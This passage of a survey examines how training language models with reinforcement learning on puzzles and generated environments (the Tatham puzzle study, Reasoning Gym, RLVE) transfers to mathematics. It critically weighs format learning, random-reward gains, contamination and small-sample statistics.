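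The collection also had faults that undermined its known answers. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verifiers for two families accepted only the stored solution, although others were valid. The researchers corrected the collection and dropped the crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters.

### Four puzzles and no mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues designed their own study to avoid the mixture. They used four grid puzzles from Simon Tatham's free online collection: Bridges, Undead, Pattern and Galaxies. In Bridges, the solver joins islands so that each has the right number of bridges, and in Undead, the solver places monsters among mirrors so that the right number are visible from each edge.

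The starting model was OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a fully open model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It had seen mathematics in its earlier training, so "no mathematics" describes only the training the researchers added. Any gain should therefore come from making better use of what the model already knew.

The starting model solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with SFT on correct solutions written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. They then did reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that proved more stable on very long responses. The reward included partial credit equal to the cube of the fraction of the board that was correct, so a half-correct board earned an eighth of the maximum partial credit. On 7×7 Bridges, accuracy rose from zero to 28%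 after SFT and to 79.5% after reinforcement learning.

The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model made 32 attempts at each. The researchers also tested it on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME:

| Training so far | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
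| SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| SFT, then standard reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

The novelty bonus gives extra reward to correct solutions that take an unusual route. For each attempt, the SFT model, kept fixed, measures how unexpected the text is. The surprise score $s$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the 100 tokens to which the SFT model gave the lowest probability $p$. An average over the whole response would hardly vary, because most of its roughly 25,000 tokens are predictable. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ among the correct attempts at one puzzle, each correct attempt receives

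$$R_{\text{new}} = R + 0.1 \times \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)$$

A correct attempt gains 0.1 if it is one standard deviation more surprising than average and loses 0.1 if it is one standard deviation less surprising. Clipping limits the change to 0.2 in either direction. Wrong attempts get no bonus, so the model can't earn reward just by writing strange text.

### Longer chains and fewer second thoughts

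To find out why puzzles helped with mathematics, Maniparambil and colleagues divided the model's responses into short passages. A small language model labelled each passage as one of nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis, or backtracking (rejecting an approach and returning to an earlier point). It was trained on labels from two DeepSeek models, which agreed with each other 86% of the time, so the counts of each kind of step are approximate.

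These are averages per attempt on OlymMATH-Hard. A chain is an unbroken run of computing, checking and setting up notation:

| | Starting model | After SFT | Standard reinforcement learning | With novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracking steps | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest chain | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

SFT introduced most of these habits. The starting model's responses had about three labelled passages, while the fine-tuned model's had about 20. Standard reinforcement learning then doubled the length of the longest chain but removed most of the hypotheses and backtracking. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model usually recognises the right approach to a puzzle, exploring alternatives only slows it down. On hard mathematics problems the first approach is often wrong, so a model that rarely reconsiders gets stuck.

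One example is a problem that asks for the minimum of a fraction in three positive variables. The standard model answered 480 in six of its 32 attempts. In one of those six, it found that the conditions for reaching 480 contradict each other but gave that answer anyway. The model trained with the bonus first assumed that all three variables were equal, checked and rejected that assumption, and then worked out the true minimum, $241 + 44\sqrt{30}$, or about 482.

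The other example is less convincing. The problem is to find the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron. Both models calculated a cosine of −7/18, which gives an obtuse angle, but the angle between two lines is by convention the acute one. The model trained with the bonus backtracked three times and eventually chose the acute angle. It justified this choice with the false claim that two edges of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 54.7°. The faces are equilateral triangles, so the angle is 60°. The model's final answer was therefore correct partly by luck.

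The overall counts also give the explanation limited support. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the standard model did not, in 24 successful attempts. The recovery pattern that the researchers were looking for, hypothesising combined with backtracking, was about eight times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, but it appeared in only three of the 24 successes.

### How much did reinforcement learning add?

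The improvement from 16 to 36 solved problems is too large to attribute to lucky sampling, but it is much harder to say how much came from the puzzles and how much from the stronger model's style of reasoning. DeepSeek Reasoner's solutions contained no mathematics problems, but they gave a model that wrote very short responses examples of working through a hard problem at length. On AIME 2025, SFT accounts for 39 of the 43 points gained at pass@32. Similarly, the score on the easier OlymMATH problems rose from 34% to 72% after SFT and barely changed after that. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's solutions to some other non-mathematical task would have shown whether puzzles matter, but Maniparambil and colleagues report no such run.

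The evidence for the reinforcement learning stage rests on few successes. OlymMATH-Hard has 100 problems, so the six-point gain from standard reinforcement learning is six more problems solved, and the bonus adds another seven. Each model made 3,200 attempts, of which the SFT model got 86 right, the standard model 91 and the model with the bonus 104. The increase from 23 to 36 solved problems came with 18 more correct attempts.

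Many of the problems counted as solved were solved only once. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 32, all 32 attempts will fail 36% of the time. Repeating the test with the same model could therefore change which problems count as solved.

Comparing the two versions of reinforcement learning shows this turnover. Both models solved the same 20 problems, only the one with the bonus solved another 16, and only the standard one solved another 9. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time, so the advantage of the bonus could easily be chance. The gain from SFT to standard reinforcement learning is no more certain. Those two models had only 13 solved problems in common, so reinforcement learning gained about 16 problems and lost about 10. According to the appendix, the 29% and 36% are results from the best training step, which favours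 both reinforcement learning models over the single SFT model.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Maniparambil and colleagues state that the final model newly solved 29 problems and lost 5 compared with the starting model, a net gain of 24, but the scores rose from 16% to 36%, a gain of 20. They also report 24 gained and 9 lost since SFT, a net gain of 15, where the scores give 13. An appendix table lists no correct attempts for the starting model, although its pass@1 of 1.5% implies about 48. Differences in scoring might explain this. If so, some of the starting model's failures may have been correct answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

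### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Maniparambil and colleagues present their result as evidence against *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting points in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

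On the 2024 AIME, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results. When the researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had answered, they found at least one sound solution for 24.

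By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed well ahead of the original at every number of attempts. The SFT stage in the puzzle study also trains a model to imitate a stronger one, so its large gains fit their view. The results on the training puzzles fit it too, because the SFT model was already near its ceiling at 32 attempts and reinforcement learning mainly made it succeed more often.

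The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger on larger puzzles. On 8×8 Bridges, a size the model had not trained on, standard reinforcement learning increased the number of correct attempts from 185 to 1,181 and raised pass@k for k up to 32. The earlier finding that training widened the range of zebra puzzles that models could solve is consistent with this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a direct reply to Yue and colleagues, claims that a curriculum, meaning training in a planned order, can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. This is plausible, because practice on easier problems could help the model solve harder ones often enough to learn from them.

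Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem, which always depends on how many attempts are allowed. Making a model more reliable can also greatly expand the range of problems it can solve within that limit. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed about 12% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. The longer chains of computing and checking seen after puzzle training could help in this way.

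The OlymMATH-Hard results can't settle the question, because 32 attempts are too few. If the SFT model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has only a 15% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, but a 99% chance within 1,024. Some of the 16 or so problems that reinforcement learning appeared to add may be ones the SFT model could already solve, but only rarely. Giving both models 1,024 attempts at each problem would be a much better test. Judging by the evaluation times Maniparambil and colleagues report, this would take about eight days on their eight-GPU machine.

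## Reasoning Gym: a hundred generators and a first test of transfer

Logic-RL trained a model on one kind of puzzle, and Maniparambil and colleagues used four. Reasoning Gym, an open library released in 2025, has more than 100 generators, each with its own verifier, so researchers can train a model on some kinds of problem and test it on others. Stojanovski and colleagues, who built the library, found gains on held-out generators and on a competition mathematics benchmark. It is hard to tell how much of these gains came from learning to solve problems, because other researchers found that same year that some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random.

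### The generators and their settings

The library covers algebra, arithmetic, geometry, algorithms, graphs, logic, code, games and pattern recognition. One generator produces numbers such as 656 to factor into primes, another scrambles a Rubik's cube, and a third draws words in large letters made of # signs for the model to read.

Stojanovski and colleagues followed three design principles. A program must be able to check every answer without human judgement. Tasks should have many possible answers, which makes guessing and other shortcuts less rewarding. Settings should control how difficult the problems are. Some tasks fall short of the second principle. One asks whether two strings have the same pattern of repeated letters, so the only possible answers are True and False.

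There are three kinds of settings. Difficulty settings change the size of a problem, such as the number of points in a network or the length of a word. Structural settings change how the problem is built, such as the types of constraint it uses or the depth of a proof. Stylistic settings change only the presentation, for example by calling the characters in a Knights and Knaves puzzle sages and fools. Because the wording is stored in templates, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues could translate 94 of the tasks and pose the same problems in 14 languages (*Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, 2026).

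The shortest-path generator shows how a difficulty setting works. It draws a grid like this one:

```
O X X X O
O O X X X
O O # O O
* X O O X
O X X O X
```

The model starts at the star and must reach the # sign by moving up, down, left or right through open cells, marked O. Here the answer is "up right right". This is forward generation, because a simple search program can find the shortest route in any such grid. The program can also tell when no route exists, and then the correct answer is "infeasible". Each side of the grid has 5 to 8 cells on the easy setting and 25 to 50 on the hard setting, so the largest grid grows from 64 cells to 2,500.

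The published example is also worded inconsistently, since the instructions call for a list of moves but the last line calls for the length of the shortest path. A model that replies "3" has answered the last line correctly, but the stored answer is the list. Training on this task would therefore teach a model which kind of answer the verifier accepts, as well as how to find a path.

Stojanovski and colleagues used the easy and hard settings to test models available in early 2025. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and Llama 4 Maverick, which had no special training for reasoning, scored 41.5%. From easy to hard, o3-mini's score fell by 33.8 points on graph problems and 71.9 on code, although the code category has only two generators. The researchers suggest that models may be applying memorised templates. The comparison is uneven because the hard setting isn't always harder.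 In 4×4 Sudoku, the hard setting blanks 6 to 10 cells, while the easy setting blanks 8 to 12. Full-size Sudoku is the same in both settings.

Adjustable difficulty also lets a model train on easy problems first. In one experiment, a model practised spelling words backwards, starting with three-letter words. The words got longer whenever its performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. A second model trained on words of all lengths from the start. On 500 new examples, the first model did better at every length, and it had learned faster. The result covers one very simple task, but RLVE, the subject of the next section, applies the same idea to 400 environments.

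### Held-out tasks from the same subject

Stojanovski and colleagues first tested transfer on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from that category. In the terms used earlier, this is level 3 transfer, to a held-out generator.

| Category | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
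|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | 6.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | 2.0 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

Every score rose, but the tests were small. Each used 50 problems and three runs, for a total of 150 answers. If the answers were independent, the difference between two scores near 50% would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the gains in algorithms and cognition could easily be due to chance. The answers aren't fully independent, because all three runs used the same 50 problems. The algebra gain is over three times its standard error, so it is more secure, but it covers only one task.

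Stojanovski and colleagues consider the games result particularly striking and suggest that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities. A score of 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150. A model that could solve one problem in a hundred would still have a 22% chance of scoring zero on 150 problems. The untrained model may therefore have had some ability that the test was too small to detect.

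### From one subject to another

In the second, more demanding test, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of four categories and tested each copy on other categories. The table gives the original scores and the change in points after training. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Test category | Original score | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
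|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| ARC | 6.5% | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

In an ARC problem, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. Scores on these problems fell slightly with both kinds of training. Most other scores rose, and many of the gains were much larger than those within a single subject. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that training on algorithms teaches step-by-step procedures that also help with algebra and geometry.

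The subjects are closer than their names suggest. The published settings for the algorithms run list ten tasks, including converting numbers between bases, measuring out water with jugs, and solving cryptarithms, which are sums with letters in place of digits. Working out an unknown digit from a sum is close to algebra. The list also includes tasks with little mathematical content, such as decoding Caesar ciphers and rotating a grid of numbers, so the result doesn't show which of the ten tasks helped.

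It is also odd that transfer was larger to a different subject than within one. Different test problems may explain part of this, since the untrained model scored 89.7% on the first arithmetic test and only 29.6% on the second. Another possible reason is that the models learned how to present their answers.

### Learning the form of an answer

During training, a correct answer earned 1 point and proper formatting earned another 0.2. The formatting reward can have more effect than its size suggests, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and four of them have the right format. Those four get 0.2, the others get 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if all eight had the right format and four were correct. On a problem that the model can't yet solve, GRPO therefore pushes it towards the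 right format as strongly as it would otherwise push it towards correct answers.

Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid early rise in reward came partly from formatting. In the games category, the reward levelled off soon afterwards, which is consistent with the model having learned the format and little else.

The test scores leave out the formatting reward, but formatting can still affect them. A verifier can credit an answer only if the answer is in the right place and in a form it can read. In one geometry problem, the model must find the orthocentre of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. The exact answer is (7/23, −28/23), but the instructions require decimals to three places and nothing else, so the stored answer is (0.304, −1.217). A model that finds the point but writes it as fractions may get no credit. The original geometry score of 0.8% could therefore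 reflect unreadable answers as well as wrong ones.

The table contains some evidence of this effect. Learning to present an answer would help about equally whatever the training subject, whereas gains from particular skills should depend on the subject. Scores on cognition tasks rose by 13.3 points after training on logic and 13.1 after training on games, and arithmetic scores rose by 16.6 points after training on algebra and 15.6 after training on algorithms. Other gains do depend on the subject. Geometry scores rose by 22.3 points after training on algorithms but only 6.0 after training on games, so formatting alone probably doesn't explain that result.

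We would expect a small gain in arithmetic under either explanation. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that arithmetic serves as a control, because the model was already good at it and its reward rose little. But a model that scores 89.7% must already be formatting nearly all of its answers correctly, so it had almost no formatting left to learn.

### Tests from outside the library

To test level 4 transfer, which is transfer to benchmarks written by people, Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. They then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

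| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 ± 1.2 | 76.7 ± 1.2 | 48.5 ± 0.7 | 58.2 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 1.2 | 45.1 ± 0.7 | 46.2 ± 0.7 |

The only clear improvement is Qwen's gain of 9.7 points on MATH. Llama trained for longer, 800 steps against Qwen's 600, but gained only 1.1 points on MATH, which is small enough to be chance. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, well within the standard error.

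Qwen improved only on MATH, perhaps partly because the two tests were set up differently. The researchers put eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, which showed the models how to set out an answer, but gave none for MATH. Training on format would therefore help more on MATH. Llama gained little on MATH, so it may have needed less help with the format, or Qwen may have learned some mathematics that Llama didn't.

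### Gains from random rewards

Mathematics gains in Qwen models need particular care. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with solving the problem. They measured the results on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
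|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang found that some supposedly wrong answers in experiments of this kind are right, which could inflate the second figure. The third is harder to dismiss because random rewards don't depend on an answer key. It is also larger than the gain from the formatting reward, so the model was probably doing more than learning to put its answers in the box.

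Random rewards can have a systematic effect because of a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it moves beyond a set range, often 20% either side of its value when the model wrote the attempt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its range is 0.68 to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit. If random updates move it below 0.68, the limit creates a pull back up, with no matching pull down. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which act equally in both directions.

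Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this can strengthen useful habits from earlier training. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning in the style of computer code. That would explain why the same treatment fails on some other models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to the survey in *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

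### Memorised problems and fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues suspected that the random rewards strengthened memory. They gave models the beginning of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question exactly, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

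Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the first set of problems was in Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report itself acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

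*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines why a model that had memorised the answers would score so poorly before training. Wu and colleagues trace part of the low score to the chat template, standard text that marks a question as a user's turn in a conversation. The base Qwen models had not learned to use the template, and their accuracy dropped sharply when it was present. Reinforcement learning with the template largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without it, so much of the apparent gain was recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

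To test random rewards without any memorised problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The answer is 8586.00036544592. Exact answers to such problems are too rare for an all-or-nothing reward to work, so the researchers gave partial credit. If $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

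$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

For the problem above, an answer of 8586.5 gets about 0.75, and 8600 still gets 0.499.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it became unstable and made no reliable progress, and when only wrong answers earned a reward, it quickly got worse. Random rewards sometimes brought slight gains on five-step problems, which the researchers attribute to format learning, but these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems.

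Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason for the gains on MATH-500 and that strong mathematical ability can't be the cause. The second claim goes too far, because RandomCalculation is not only free of memorised problems but also differs from MATH-500 in content, difficulty and reward. They report that tokens in the model's ten-step solutions typically had a probability of about 0.5, which leaves no bias for the safety limit to reinforce. Random rewards should therefore fail on these problems even if contamination played no part in the earlier gains. Newly written competition problems would separate the two explanations better, provided the model was confident on them, because it could not have memorised the answers.

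More recent evidence also suggests that contamination isn't the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2, an open model, on prompts that gave an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. A coin toss decided the reward. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen.

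*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. The size of the effect matters more than its cause for measuring transfer, because a model can gain tens of points on a mathematics test without learning anything from the problems it practised on.

### The control that a transfer claim needs

A transfer claim therefore requires a control run like the one described earlier, in which the reward doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, with everything else unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the full gain of 29.1 points falls to 15.3 after subtracting the gain from a formatting reward, or to 7.7 after subtracting the gain from random rewards instead.

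A fair comparison also requires testing the untrained model under conditions that let it perform well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt, since these require no further training. Testing the untrained model without the chat template would have shown that much of the gain in Wu and colleagues' experiment was illusory. Using test problems newer than the model rules out memorised answers, and testing a second model family helps show whether a gain depends on one model's peculiarities.

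Stojanovski and colleagues meet some of these conditions. The tests within Reasoning Gym use freshly generated problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to matter, but formatting can still affect scores. On MATH, they also tested a second model family, which showed almost no gain. They report no run without the correctness reward, so the size of the real transfer remains unknown. The findings about random rewards don't prove that Qwen's 9.7-point gain isn't real, because they mostly concern base models. Wu and colleagues saw only marginal gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to use the chat template. Stojanovski and colleagues also used an instruction-trained model, though a smaller and more general one.

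### Games compared with mathematics and code

Another control is to train copies of one model in the same way on different subjects, then give them all the same test. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) did this with Reasoning Gym as the test. GlyphBench has over 360 game tasks, from Snake to dungeon exploration, and displays each game as a grid of text symbols. The model chooses a move, sees the new grid and chooses again.

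They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. Each copy, and the original model, then made three attempts at each of 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt. The original model solved 56.0%, the code-trained model 59.0%, the mathematics-trained model 62.3% and the game-trained model 63.5%.

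Gameplay gave a gain of 7.4 points and mathematics gave 6.3, so most of the improvement didn't depend on playing games. The 95% interval for the 1.2-point difference is 0.4 to 2.0, but it accounts only for uncertainty in the test. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each model once, so repeating the training could change which gain is larger.

The ranking also depended on the token limit and the measure of success. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics-trained model was ahead, and at 16,000 the two were too close to rank. At 32,000 tokens, the mathematics-trained model solved 74.7% of problems at least once in three attempts, against 74.2% for the other model, a difference that could also be due to chance.

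The comparison may have favoured games, because the 100 game tasks are generators that keep producing new situations, while the 100 mathematics problems were fixed. Each training step used 32 groups of attempts, so each mathematics problem would come up about 32 times in 100 steps. A comparison with a generator of mathematics problems would have been fairer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from games and how much came from fresh problems.

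Part of the gain probably comes from finishing within the token limit. The original model hit the limit in 22.6% of its attempts and the game-trained model in 6.5%, and the average response shortened from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The gain also shrank as the limit rose, from 9.2 points at 8,000 tokens to 8.4 at 16,000 and 7.4 at 32,000, as expected if some of the original model's failures were unfinished answers. Mathematics and code training shortened responses too, so shorter responses can't fully explain the differences between the three models.

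Outside Reasoning Gym, the improvement disappeared. On 183 recent competition problems from MathArena, the original model scored 78.6% and the game-trained model 78.4%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the models on two versions of SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software and comes closest to level 5, practical work. The score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one version and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on the other, but neither change was statistically clear.

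## RLVE: four hundred environments that adjust their difficulty

Reasoning Gym's generators have difficulty settings, but someone has to choose them, and the best choice changes as the model improves. RLVE, short for reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments, adjusts the difficulty automatically in 400 environments. Zeng and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They found that a model trained on more environments does better on environments it has never seen. It is less certain that training on more environments also helps on outside tests, because later studies got mixed results.

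Many of the 400 environments adapt problems from programming contests, but the model has to work out each answer itself instead of writing a program. Others cover sorting, puzzles, optimisation and mathematical operations. One makes integration problems by differentiating random functions, as Lample and Charton did.

### How the difficulty rises

Every environment has whole-number difficulty levels that start at 0 and have no upper limit. In the sorting environment, a list at level $d$ has roughly $3 \times 1.1^d$ numbers, so it has three at level 0, eight at level 10 and twenty at level 20. Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that anyone who can solve harder problems can also solve easier ones. For example, anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten by adding a number smaller than the rest, sorting all eleven and ignoring the first.

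During training, each environment draws its problems from a window of levels, which moves as follows:

1. The window starts with level 0 only.
2. Each new problem gets a level drawn at random from the window, and the model makes 16 attempts at it.
3. The program counts attempts and successes at the window's top level. After at least 128 attempts, or eight problems, it calculates the accuracy.
4. If the accuracy is 90% or more, the program adds the next level to the window. The counts then restart from zero, whatever the result.
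5. The window holds at most four levels, so after that each new level pushes out the lowest one.

In the sorting environment, the model therefore begins with lists of three numbers. If it sorts 120 of 128 lists correctly (94%), level 1 becomes available. If it sorts only 110 correctly (86%), it stays at level 0 and the count starts again. After four promotions, the window covers levels 1 to 4. Once the model reaches level 20, it practises on lists of about 15 to 20 numbers.

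With a threshold of 90%, most problems remain useful until the difficulty rises, even though the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt succeeds. If each of the 16 attempts has an independent 90% chance of success, all of them succeed only 19% of the time. At 99% they all succeed 85% of the time, so waiting for near-perfect accuracy would waste most of the problems.

The rule never lowers the difficulty, but if a lucky run opens a level too early, the other levels in the window still supply easier problems. The rule can't help when the model fails even at level 0.

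Partial credit helps with problems that are slightly too hard. In the sorting environment, an attempt with $x$ of its $N$ numbers in the right place earns $(x/N)^{10}$. An attempt that sorts ten numbers correctly except for two that are swapped has eight in the right place and earns 0.11. A group of attempts can therefore have different rewards, and provide a training signal, even if none is fully correct.

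### Why fixed ranges stall or waste attempts

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared the moving window with three fixed ranges of difficulty levels: 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. They also tracked the share of useful problems, meaning those on which the model's attempts earned different rewards.

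With difficulty levels 0 to 1, the model soon mastered everything the environment could produce. The share of useful problems fell to zero and learning stopped, even though the generator could still make unlimited new lists.

The range from 0 to 100 had the opposite problem. By the formula above, a list has about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 41,000 at level 100. From level 84 upwards, the sorted list would exceed the model's output limit of 8,192 tokens even at one token per number. Filtering out the useless problems, as *DAPO* does, keeps them out of the training update but doesn't recover the computing time, because the model has already attempted them. If only a fifth of the problems are useful, the model has to attempt five problems on average for each one it can learn from.

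The moving window kept the share of useful problems highest. It also matched or beat the fixed range of 0 to 20 on new problems from the same environment, even though the test used levels 0 to 19, which favoured the fixed range.

For one environment, somebody could find a good fixed range of difficulty levels by trial and error. With hundreds, that is impractical, because level 5 in one environment may be far harder than level 5 in another. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments, the top levels after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12. Training on levels 0 to 20 in every environment gave all four models worse results than the moving windows did. But this was a weak comparison, because at least eight of the 21 levels were above any the moving windows had reached. A fixed range of 0 to 5 might have come much closer to those results.

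### One environment or 256

Zeng and colleagues then varied the number of environments. The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and the third had 16 environments, including SAT and shortest paths. The largest had 256. Each collection included all the smaller ones, and the moving window set the difficulty in every case.

The test consisted of 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments, at levels 0 to 4. The four models were the Qwen base model and three 1.5-billion-parameter models with some prior training in reasoning. All four scored higher with each larger collection.

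A likely reason the multiplication environment did worst is that all its problems reward the same procedure. The model can keep raising its reward by getting better at carrying digits, which is little use for colouring a graph. A shortage of data doesn't explain the result, because the environment can produce unlimited problems. Training on 256 environments reinforces habits that help in many of them far more often than it reinforces any single procedure. These habits might include reading unfamiliar rules carefully, keeping track of intermediate results and checking an answer before giving it.

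A larger collection may also help simply because it is more likely to contain something close to a test environment. The test includes MinimumSpanningTree, which asks for the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. The 256 training environments include at least five others about spanning trees, while the 16 include none. The test also has CountdownClose, and the largest collection has CountdownEqual. Zeng and colleagues did not report separate results for test environments with and without a similar training environment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such pairs.

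The experiment also used only one collection of each size, so the result for a single environment may depend heavily on the choice of multiplication. A more varied task might have transferred better.

### Tests outside the 400 environments

The best-known result starts from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model from Nvidia's work on prolonged reinforcement learning. Its training had used over 20,000 hours on H100 processors and about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, science and instruction following, and its scores had stopped improving.

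Training this model on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training for another 3,600 GPU hours instead raised the average by 0.49 points. The benchmarks were the 2024 and 2025 AIME, OlympiadBench and OMEGA-500 in mathematics, LiveCodeBench in programming, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) in general reasoning. OMEGA-500's problems come from generators, so the average doesn't purely measure transfer to problems written by people.

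This comparison addresses one doubt raised by the experiments on random rewards, because a model should have had little left to learn about presenting answers after 20,000 hours of reinforcement learning. Extra training alone also added almost nothing in the continued run.

The continued run, though, is a weak baseline for judging the value of generated environments. The model had already learned most of what it could from those 136,000 problems, so any good new collection might have helped. DeepMath-103K, the expensive set of mathematics problems mentioned earlier, would have been an obvious comparison, but Zeng and colleagues tested it only with a different starting model.

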